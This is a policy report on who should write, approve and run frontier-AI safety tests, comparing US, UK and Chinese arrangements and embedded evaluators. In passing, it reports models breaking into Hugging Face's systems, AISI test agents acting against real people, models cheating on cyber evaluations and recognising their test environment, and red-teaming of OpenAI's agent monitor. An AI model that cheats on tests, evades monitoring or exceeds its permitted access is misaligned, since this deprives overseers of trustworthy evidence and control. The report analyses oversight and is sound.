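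Developers can choose how hard testers look for a dangerous ability, though they can't set a pass rate of exactly 3/7. If testers spend two days trying to bring out the ability, every model that lacks it will pass, and so will some that have it. Longer testing would catch more of the models that have it. When a model passes, the developer can truthfully report that two days of expert testing found nothing.

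The model also predicts that a developer will offer no useful test if the regulator would approve its systems without one. If the regulator already believes that 60% of systems are safe, it approves everything without evidence, and an informative test can only reduce the number of approvals. Most frontier models need no regulator's approval before release, so their developers are in much the same position unless customers or courts demand more evidence, or the developers are cautious enough to seek it themselves.

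### Sponsored medical studies

If sponsors can influence results through design, their studies should favour them more often even when the work is technically sound. Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues (2017) examined this for drugs and medical devices in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, which compiles medical evidence. They reviewed 75 papers that compared studies by source of funding.

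In one review, studies sponsored by the manufacturer reported favourable results on effectiveness 1.27 times as often as other studies (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37). If half of the other studies favoured a product, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies also reached favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). For harms, the interval of 0.64 to 2.93 was too wide to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

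The usual measures of research quality didn't explain the gap. Sponsored studies did about as well as others on most of them, and better on blinding (keeping patients and researchers unaware of who receives which treatment). Lundh and colleagues concluded that the standard checks miss some of the bias. For instance, a company can run a careful trial that compares its drug with too low a dose of a rival's.

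Heres, Davis and colleagues (2006) reviewed trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. In 90% of the company-sponsored trials, the overall outcome favoured the sponsor's drug. When trials compared olanzapine with risperidone, which drug did better depended on which company paid. A sponsor might get better results because it funds trials only of drugs that already look promising, but that can't explain why the result changed with the sponsor, since each drug can't be better than the other for the same patients. Heres and colleagues pointed to choices such as doses, entry criteria and statistical methods as possible explanations.

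The 27% sponsor advantage in the Cochrane review is much smaller than the doubling of approvals in the model, from 30 to 60, although the two figures measure different things. Drug companies also face controls that most frontier developers don't, including registered protocols and an agency that can reject a trial's design. The bias in developers' own AI tests could therefore be larger or smaller than 27%. Measuring it would require matched tests by developers and outsiders, but developers' reports usually omit the settings needed to match them.

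### The Boeing 737 MAX

In US aviation, manufacturers carry out much of the approval of their own aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed selected employees to certify parts of their employers' designs on its behalf, because it has too few specialists to check everything and the manufacturers' engineers know the aircraft better.

The 737 MAX had new software, MCAS, that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a reading from a single sensor. Two of the planes crashed after faulty readings, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

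Boeing had tested how pilots would cope if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that these simulator tests reproduced the tail's movement but not the failed sensor behind it, which would also have set off several alarms. The pilots in the tests therefore faced an easier problem than the crews of the two aircraft that crashed, so the results could be reassuring without being falsified.

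Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time it activated from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, without making sure that everyone at the FAA who needed to know understood the change. An international group of aviation authorities reported in 2019 that the FAA had at first kept safety-critical work, including system safety assessments, but later delegated it to Boeing. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, 39% of the Boeing employees who answered an internal survey about this delegated work said they had perceived undue pressure.

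In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for pilot training about how MCAS worked. The case is therefore an imperfect example of the model, in which everybody tells the truth, and stricter test design alone might not have prevented the crashes.

The FAA delegated work during decades in which flying became much safer, so two crashes don't show that delegation always fails. Congress kept the system when it reformed it in 2020, but limited delegation for critical systems until the FAA has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. Boeing's employees were also checking their company's aircraft against safety requirements set by the FAA, whereas a frontier developer usually sets its own.

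### What the developers' case supports

Developers have good arguments for a central role in planning tests. They know which data they used, where earlier versions failed and which tools a product will have. They can examine a model during training, months before an outsider normally sees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers. The company requires a safety review before a model advances to the next stage. An outside institute that receives the finished model shortly before launch would miss the first two stages.

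Developers can also act quickly. In August 2026, OpenAI said it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned training run. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra until the model could meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI made these costly decisions without a regulator's order, but it tightened its rules only after its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

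Tests set by outsiders may be out of date before anyone uses them. The British network that took five months to build and five hours to solve came from one of the most experienced public testing bodies. A rule written into law would be harder to replace. The National Law Review gives this as a reason to require companies to show that their controls work, rather than have government prescribe each technical detail.

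The developer's knowledge of the system is a strong reason for it to propose the plan. A regulator that writes the plan from scratch will probably overlook a tool or a failure that the developer's engineers could easily have named. The developer can put that knowledge in the proposal, as drug companies do in their protocols, so the approver only needs to understand the system well enough to notice what is missing. That takes less expertise than designing every test.

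The developer has early access to the system and can act quickly, which are reasons to let it run many of the tests and stop at any time without approval. Proceeding should need someone else's approval, because the developer gains from a quick decision while others bear part of the risk. If approval takes months, the delay does harm, including to people who would have used a safe product. The approver can shorten the delay by agreeing to the plan during training, so that it only has to judge the results at the end.

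Tests can become obsolete, which is a good reason to let developers propose changes, but it doesn't show that developers should approve those changes themselves. Their own thresholds also become outdated. Much of the framework that OpenAI was rewriting in August dated from 2023, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made major revisions just as their models were getting close to a threshold. A change may be necessary at that point, but that is also when the developer has the most to gain from it.

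The best argument for letting developers approve their own plans is that nobody else is ready to do it. Anthropic has said that broad outside review isn't feasible because there are no well-established organisations to carry it out. An approver without enough skill could block safe systems, pass dangerous ones or copy whatever the developer suggests. This argument justifies self-approval for as long as qualified reviewers are lacking. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help fill the gap by committing to work with such organisations, which would give them a reason to form.

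Anthropic's other main argument, that a company can't safely stop alone while its rivals continue, supports having an outside approver. If every developer needed the same approval at the same gate, a careful company that waited would no longer fall behind, at least not behind rivals under the same rules.

Developers who are confident in their systems should also lose little from stricter tests. In the Kamenica and Gentzkow example, the same 30 safe systems are approved under the fully revealing test as under the developer's preferred one, and only unsafe systems lose approval. Real tests are imperfect, so some safe systems would fail. A developer therefore has good reason to want more test runs, a right to appeal and a say in the design, but it can have all of these without approving its own plan.

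## When the government writes the plan

In the Kamenica and Gentzkow example, the developer's preferred test passes 30 unsafe systems along with 30 safe ones. A regulator who designed the test would make it fully revealing, so that it passed only the safe systems. This is the simplest argument for having the government write the plan. The argument assumes that officials know how to build such a test, want to see the result and can act on it. Existing arrangements meet those conditions unevenly.

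| Arrangement | Who writes the tests | Who runs them | Who decides on release |
|---|---|---|---|
| US framework under Executive Order 14409 | Security agencies | Security agencies, as far as is known | The developer |
| US Commerce Department's AI centre | The centre, as far as is known | The centre, with the access the developer grants | The developer |
| UK AI Security Institute | The institute | The institute, with the access the developer grants | The developer |
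| China's generative AI standard | The state sets the format, sample sizes and pass marks; the provider writes the questions | The provider, or a firm it hires | In effect the regulator, because the provider must file with it |

The US and British arrangements can show officials that a model is dangerous, but give them no power to stop its release.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Its third section, printed in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave three bodies 60 days to set up a review of new models. They were the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and CISA, the federal cyber defence agency. The review works as follows:

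1. The agencies build a classified benchmarking process that measures a model's advanced cyber abilities.
2. The Director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still under development reaches the threshold.
4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The access comes with protections for the developer's confidential information and intellectual property.
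5. The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

Developers take part voluntarily. The order also says that nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new AI models.

Under the order, the 30 days come before the release to partners, though many news reports describe them as a preview before the public launch. A developer that gives partners the model a month before launch could therefore show it to the government two months ahead of the public. The 30 days are a maximum, and the order sets no minimum.

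The NSA's threshold determines which models the government would like to examine, but it is not an acceptance criterion. The order doesn't specify what result would be unacceptable or what should happen after one. If officials find on day 12 that a model can break into a power company's network, the developer can still release it on schedule without departing from the order.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists three ways the review could miss a dangerous model: a major developer may decline to take part, the agencies may define covered models too narrowly, or the review may be too short. It also notes that the administration used a stronger measure when it required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities. Developers who remember that may find a voluntary review hard to refuse.

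### What the government disclosed in August

The agencies met their deadline. On 3 August a White House official confirmed that the framework was final but gave no details of its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The White House has also withheld the framework itself from the public, although it is not classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The White House didn't disclose when companies would start using the framework, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

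The document was still unpublished in September, when the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, urged the White House to release it. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

OpenAI announced in June that it would comply with the order, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it had submitted its model Astra and called the process productive. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Astra*, this was the first model OpenAI had rated as having a "critical" level of cyber ability. Neither OpenAI nor the government appears to have disclosed which tests Astra took, whether it crossed the NSA's threshold, or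 whether the review changed anything about the release.

Other models have probably gone through review too. A senior US official told Politico that American officials wanted to examine Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller OpenAI models before foreign testers saw them, and that this had been the policy with every new frontier model. ITPro had received no reply from either company when it published *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, which relays the Politico report.

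### One agency sets and applies the standard

In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the Director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the access to catch a mistake, such as a threshold so high that a dangerous model never becomes a covered model. Liu proposes bringing in outside assessors. Liu also points out that the order has no criteria for trusted partners, so a hospital network that doesn't get early access can't find out what it lacked.

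Other agencies also do both jobs. The FDA, for example, sets standards for drugs and decides whether each drug meets them. But its rules are public, it tells companies why it rejected their drugs, and outside scientists can criticise its decisions. The NSA's tests and threshold are classified, so Liu's objection is stronger there.

The NSA spies on foreign networks as well as protecting American ones, so it may also have its own use for a model that is good at hacking. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* suggests that the framework's real purpose is to give the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with both offensive and defensive cyber work. There is no public evidence that this has affected a review, but there probably wouldn't be, because the results are classified. If the head start is the main purpose, a completed review shouldn't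 reassure customers that a model is safe.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the test tasks. A realistic hacking test may contain unpatched flaws or reveal which systems officials worry about most. Secrecy also keeps developers from training for the test. According to techUK (2024), a trade association, Britain's institute at first kept its detailed results and methods private for a similar reason, to prevent manipulation.

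The case for hiding the threshold is weaker. Hiding it would keep developers from aiming just below it, but would also keep them from planning their own tests around it. The case is weakest for the framework, which would presumably cover things like who may handle a model and how a developer can dispute a finding. Drug regulators publish rules of this kind. The White House chose not to classify the framework, so national security is a poor reason for withholding it.

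### The Commerce Department's testing centre

The government's other channel for testing, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is older and covers more dangers. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. Its main work stayed roughly the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*.

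On 5 May 2026 the centre announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated the agreements they had signed in 2024. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The centre tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, whereas the executive order's benchmarks cover only cyber abilities.

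According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, the centre has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after an executive order in September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

The agreements allow tests both before and after release. Carvao (2026) writes in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* that the work includes attacking the models, accessing proprietary versions and trying to get around safeguards. Earlier tests of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models found vulnerabilities that the companies later patched. This supports the case for government testing, because both companies had good commercial reasons to find the flaws themselves.

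Little is public about who chooses the tests. The centre appears to choose its own, while each developer controls access to its model. Elliot Jones, a researcher at Britain's Ada Lovelace Institute, described the British and American institutes in the same way in an interview by Frazier, Jones and Patja (2024), *Elliot Jones on the Importance and Current Limitations of AI Testing*, saying that companies decided what to share and the government worked with what it got. The Congressional Research Service adds that the 2024 agreements did not provide for telling the public about the tests. So the figure of 40 evaluations shows that the centre is busy, but not how hard the tests were or how many models did badly.

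### Britain's AI Security Institute

The UK government has committed to working towards principles and standards for the most capable systems. Its testing body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October, that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". It wants to contribute to an industry-wide effort on best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

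The AI Security Institute (AISI) chooses and builds many of its own tests, and it publishes far more about them than its American counterparts. It said in 2024 that it concentrates on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing ones. But its findings don't bind anyone. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reports that all 22 models AISI had tested were vulnerable to attempts to bypass their safeguards, a result that would have held up every one of them if models had to pass the tests to proceed.

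Because participation is voluntary, AISI can also lose access for reasons unrelated to safety. It didn't get to test Claude Mythos 5.1 before the model launched on 1 September 2026, and Anthropic said no organisation outside the United States had access. Later that month, according to Politico, the White House asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share three more models until US authorities had tested them.

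By October AISI was again testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. It had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model's public release, according to ITPro. AI minister Kanishka Narayan acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume it will always have such access. A binding British rule might help preserve that access, since developers want to sell in Britain, but it could also lead some to launch there later or not at all.

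### China's prescribed pass marks

China gives its regulator a much larger role. Under rules from 2023, the provider of a public generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities. A technical document, TC260-003, set out in February 2024 what the assessment should contain. Its main requirements for testing a service's answers were these:

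| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the service produce prohibited content? | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions that it should refuse? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| Does it answer questions that it should answer? | 500 | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, has applied since November 2025 and takes precedence over these 2024 figures where they differ. Both are formally recommendations, but a provider that has to satisfy the regulator has a strong reason to follow them.

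This is closer to a full test plan than anything in the US order, because it sets sample sizes and pass marks before anyone sees a result. The third test also catches a service that is safe only because it refuses everything. The specimen plan's requirement that Larch complete 240 repairs serves a similar purpose.

A sample of 1,000 also separates good services from bad ones fairly well, if the questions are sound. A service that gives unacceptable answers to 8% of questions has about a 99% chance of passing, while one that does so for 12% has about a 3% chance.

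But with a single pass mark for all kinds of content, a service can pass while failing completely on one kind. Suppose 50 of the 2,000 questions concern one type of harm. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of them. A service that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%, well above the pass mark.

The 90% mark also shows what kind of danger the authorities had in mind. A service can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, which might be tolerable for insults or political slips but not for instructions for making a nerve agent. The document lists 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and infringement of people's rights. Its required tests deal mainly with the content of a service's answers, and don't measure how far a model can get through a simulated network or how much it helps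 a novice in a laboratory.

Providers build the question banks to the state's specification and can run the assessment themselves. A provider can therefore know every question in advance, so even a detailed government plan leaves it some of a developer's usual advantages. If the regulator wrote its own questions and kept them secret, providers would lose this advance knowledge.

Carvao warns against treating the Chinese and American systems as equivalent, because China's is closely tied to information control. The method could still work for other dangers. For example, a government could prescribe sample sizes and pass marks for hacking tests without adopting any of China's rules on content.

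### What government tests add

Government testers don't earn money when a model goes on sale, so they have less reason to choose easy tasks or stop testing early. They can also use classified information, which helps them judge whether a hacking technique would work against real targets. Jones notes that when government testers build the tests themselves, companies don't know exactly what's in them, which makes the tests harder to game.

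Results from one tester are also easier to compare, because the scaffold and scoring rule can stay the same for every model. The AI Security Institute tested open-weight and closed models for cyber ability and found that two recent open-weight models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Policymakers need figures like these to judge how long restricting the leading models will keep an ability scarce, and no single developer is well placed to produce them.

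Governments can also test an open-weight model without the developer's permission. AISI and the US centre jointly assessed China's Kimi K3 in July and found that it trailed the leading American closed models on cyber tasks. But once a model is public, a test can no longer block its release.

Test results from different countries are hard to compare unless governments agree on methods. OpenAI and Anthropic have objected that the British and American institutes don't use standardised tests, according to Raconteur. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of testing bodies from nine countries and the EU completed its first joint guidance on evaluation in July. Common guidance should make results easier to compare, but two institutes can follow it and still use different tasks and pass marks.

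### Staffing, speed and politics

Few people can test frontier models well, and many of them have worked for the developers. Jones expected the institutes to train new testers over time, which would ease the shortage. Meanwhile, hiring from companies creates a political problem. Tom's Hardware reports that Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, lost his job as director of the US centre after four days because White House officials were concerned about his ties to Anthropic. He had given up Anthropic shares to take the job. A government that rejects people who have worked for a developer will struggle to find anyone who knows how these models behave.

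Funding is also uncertain. Executive Order 14409 relies on existing budgets, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear what resources the agencies would have for technical work such as building the benchmarks.

A shortage of testers matters more when one institute has to clear every model. The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber tests after its own test agents acted against real people in July. Several of its teams worked on tighter internet controls, live monitoring and a review of test designs, and it could resume most testing only at the end of September, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If British law had required those tests before release, either developers would have had to wait or the government would have had to waive the rule.

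Government testers face the same technical problems as companies. In July AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In an earlier exercise, an AI agent in one of AISI's isolated test environments identified the organisation by name, despite its engineers' initial precautions. Evaluation awareness can therefore distort government tests too.

Official standards are slow to change, which is a particular problem for limits on testing effort. AISI has found that letting agents use more computing power changes how capable they appear. If a government standard capped the computing power used in tests for three years, testers could follow it exactly and still badly underestimate new models. A standard can reduce this problem by fixing the type of harm and the pass mark while letting testers update the tasks and limits.

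Political influence is harder to fix through better drafting. The US centre has no permanent basis in law, so an administration can redirect it without asking Congress. Federal policy has also changed direction repeatedly. President Trump revoked his predecessor's AI order in January 2025 and set up a voluntary review of frontier models in June 2026. The White House Accord followed in September, and Trump called its approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

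The government may also be in conflict with a company whose models it tests. In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, and two lawsuits were unresolved in May. Many people would suspect retaliation if a federal test then went badly for Anthropic, and others might suspect a deal if it went well. Published criteria and a right of appeal would protect the developer, as well as shielding honest testers from these suspicions. Carvao includes both among the safeguards that early testing needs, along with limits set in law, fixed timelines and protection from political interference.

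Coverage is narrow in every country considered here. The NSA's benchmarks leave out biological weapons and systems that act against their operators' wishes. The review covers only top-tier products from American developers, according to a Politico report cited by Semafor. China's tests focus on content. None of these arrangements takes a frontier model from simulation through studies with people to a monitored trial, with the government deciding at each stage whether it can proceed.

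Voluntary testing also puts companies that take part at a disadvantage. Jones explained that if one company lets an institute test its model and a competitor doesn't, only the faults in the first company's model are exposed, even if both models have them. A requirement that applied to every developer whose models exceed a set level of capability would remove that disadvantage.

Some developers want clearer instructions. In 2024, Jones and his co-authors heard from companies, academics and others that they would "love regulators to tell them" which evaluations they need. This weakens the argument that official test plans would be an unwelcome burden on the industry, though companies may want to know which tests to run without wanting the government to approve each release. According to Jones, companies in the British scheme also didn't know whether they were supposed to change anything when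 the institute showed them a worrying result. A government could address this by stating in the plan which results call for a repair, a further test or a delay.

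## Dividing authority among developers, regulators and outside evaluators

Developers know their systems best but gain from a quick release. Government testers don't profit from a release, but there are few of them, and in the United States and Britain they can't block one. Most recent proposals therefore divide the four roles among several organisations: writing the plan, approving it, running the tests and deciding on the result. Many also involve outside evaluators, who work for neither the developer nor the government.

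### Who should write which test

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, a paper from the University of Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, consider who should create the tests. They describe four approaches:

- **A government institute works alone.** It can use classified information and is independent of the companies, but the work is expensive and doesn't help other evaluators develop.
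- **A government institute works with hired experts.** This adds specialist knowledge, at the price of coordinating the two.
- **Outside groups work independently with grants.** The money comes from governments, foundations or AI companies. Several groups can try different methods and repeat each other's work, but quality is harder to control.
- **The AI company does it.** It has the expertise and can work cheaply, but it has an interest in a favourable result.

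The paper numbers eight criteria for choosing among these approaches, although its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: the expertise required, the need for classified information, the urgency, and whether the test's creator has good reasons to prevent the harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it requires, its cost, the technical skill needed, and how easily someone else can verify that the test works.

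The choice takes two steps. Officials first work out who is capable of developing the test, then ask which of those organisations would be fastest and which are independent enough. If a capable organisation's interests conflict with the public's, they also ask whether a public body would notice a faulty test, and how soon. The paper applies this to three examples:

| Test | What it requires | Who should develop it |
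|---|---|---|
| Can the model give detailed instructions for an advanced biological weapon? | Possibly classified information, and extensive access to the model | Government institutes, in-house |
| How much does the model help people towards a biological weapon using unclassified information? | Biological expertise, but no special access | Several outside groups with public funding, and perhaps AI companies under a legal duty |
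| Can the model assist cyberattacks, judging only from its answers to prompts? | Some security expertise, but no special access | The same as for the unclassified biological test |

The two biological tests go to different developers, so a rule giving all of biology to one agency would be too crude. Classified data and model access matter more here than a test's subject.

The criteria can also conflict. Thurnherr and colleagues say that the quickest organisation should develop an urgent test, but that may be the AI company, which has the most to gain from an easy one. They don't weight the criteria, and they accept that the framework isn't detailed enough to settle every case. Their assumption that studies with people would be fairly cheap to develop also looks optimistic given the later laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks and 153 participants. However, much of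 that effort goes into running a study rather than designing it.

The framework covers only one role, writing the test plan, and only part of that. A government institute could create an excellent test, and the developer could still ignore the result.

### Proposals for the other roles

Approval regulation would give the government the final decision. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, define it as a set of minimum experiments combined with a government licence that depends at least partly on their results. They doubt that simply copying drug regulation would suit frontier AI, because the regulated product is hard to define, no one can estimate the odds of harm, and several companies may share responsibility for one system.

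*Certified Safe* proposes a version for only the largest AI projects, with one gate before large-scale training and another before deployment. At the first gate, the large model hasn't been trained yet, so the regulator can judge only the developer's security, its plans and predictions based on smaller models. This evidence is weaker than tests of the finished model, but the regulator can review it before the developer's staff start using a powerful new model internally.

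Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, published a blueprint in August 2026 that leaves more of the work with developers. Developers would write their own safety frameworks, and a regulator would check the frameworks against minimum standards before approving them. California's law doesn't require anyone to approve a framework. Under the blueprint, a regulator could reject a framework that promised only to "consider appropriate measures", if the minimum standards were more precise than that.

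Under a third proposal, frontier AI auditing, an outside organisation would verify a developer's safety and security claims using confidential information. A proposed scale of four AI Assurance Levels runs from AAL-1, an audit of limited duration, to AAL-4, continuous verification designed to withstand deception. The level describes how rigorous the audit was, and even a dangerous system could be audited thoroughly, so buyers would also need to read the findings.

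The US government could also use its federally funded research and development centres, such as those run by RAND and MITRE. Agencies finance these centres under long-term contracts, and many can handle both classified information and companies' secrets. The centres could employ testers when an agency has no post for them, but an agency under political pressure could pass that pressure on to a centre that depends on its money.

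Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body in 2026. A common standard would make test results easier to compare, but a body that only sets standards still needs a law, a regulator or a contract to make them binding.

The table compares these arrangements. Where a proposal leaves a role open, the entry shows how similar schemes usually work.

| Arrangement | Writes the plan | Approves it | Runs the tests | Decides on the result |
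|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval regulation | Developer, including the regulator's minimum experiments | Regulator | Mostly the developer | Regulator |
| Approved frameworks | Developer | Regulator, against minimum standards | Whoever the framework names | Whoever the framework names |
| Auditing with assurance levels | Developer | Developer | Developer, with checks by the auditor | Developer, unless a law or contract requires a certain result |
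| Federally funded centre | Centre and its sponsoring agency | Agency | Centre | Developer, unless a law gives the agency that power |
| Standards body | Body sets the common methods; developer fills in the rest | Whoever a law or contract names | Developer or an outside laboratory | Whoever a law or contract names |
| Embedded evaluators in 2026 | Evaluator, within an agreed scope | Developer and evaluator, by agreement | Evaluator | Developer |

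Only approval regulation necessarily takes the release decision away from the developer. The other arrangements can greatly improve the evidence while leaving that decision with the developer.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model shortly before release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model.

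Embedded evaluators work inside an AI company but are employed by another organisation. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outsiders access like an employee's. Anthropic gave details in October and OpenAI in November, after both had signed the White House Accord.

#### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that compared developers' safety frameworks, had started to receive this access. Its six members have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains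 that Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for its competitors. For the same reason, other METR staff can't see the team's work, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing the redacted material.

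Evaluators have not always had such terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was written under an earlier agreement that let Anthropic veto publication and redact anything. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But even an unused veto can influence a report, because evaluators may soften a criticism to get the rest published.

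Redactions still limit what readers can check. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on extensive confidential data about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions were redacted.

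Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. The company plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

#### Four evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. Each organisation has its own task, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication.

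Apollo Research has the broadest assignment. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to subvert the controls on them or their successors. The team will examine training, evaluations and internal use, and assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run to date of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from the research group Transluce, describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but it will publish some of them, according to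 ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

The table sets out the main terms for each of the five engagements.

| Evaluator | Who sets the scope | Who pays | What the company can hold back | Can the evaluator add a test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The two agree it, with broad internal access | METR | Narrow categories of information, but not the report | Probably, given its access |
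| METR at OpenAI | OpenAI and METR choose the run; METR sets priorities within it | METR | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay | Yes, within that run |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | The two agree on four claims to assess | Little reported | Confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Yes, if it bears on those claims |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The two agree which tests to review | Little reported | Results about models that only OpenAI's staff use | Yes, on the agreed models |
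| Goodfire at OpenAI | The two agree it, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | Little reported | Confidential information; OpenAI can also request a delay | Unclear |

None of the five appears to have the power to stop a release. They can warn the company and, within limits, the public.

The terms of an outside evaluation can limit what the evaluator publishes from staff interviews. Suppose an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo Research that a safety monitor was switched off for a week. Under terms quoted by thezvi, Apollo Research can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo Research can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms prevent Apollo Research from publishing rumours, but the public may hear about a refusal and never learn what the engineer said.

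Critics argue that OpenAI gives outside evaluators far less access than an employee has. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, says that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI also often approves the members of the teams. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The first reports will show whether the evaluators had enough access, and a longer engagement could correct some of the gaps.

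Even limited access can produce useful findings. In an exercise METR reported in October, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. They found several new weaknesses and learned that OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the exercise began. The company has since extended monitoring to all such runs of its most capable models.

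Time was a greater constraint in the investigation of the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that three outside researchers had six days on site and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. A developer can give evaluators generous access but too little time to use it.

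### What outside evaluators can verify

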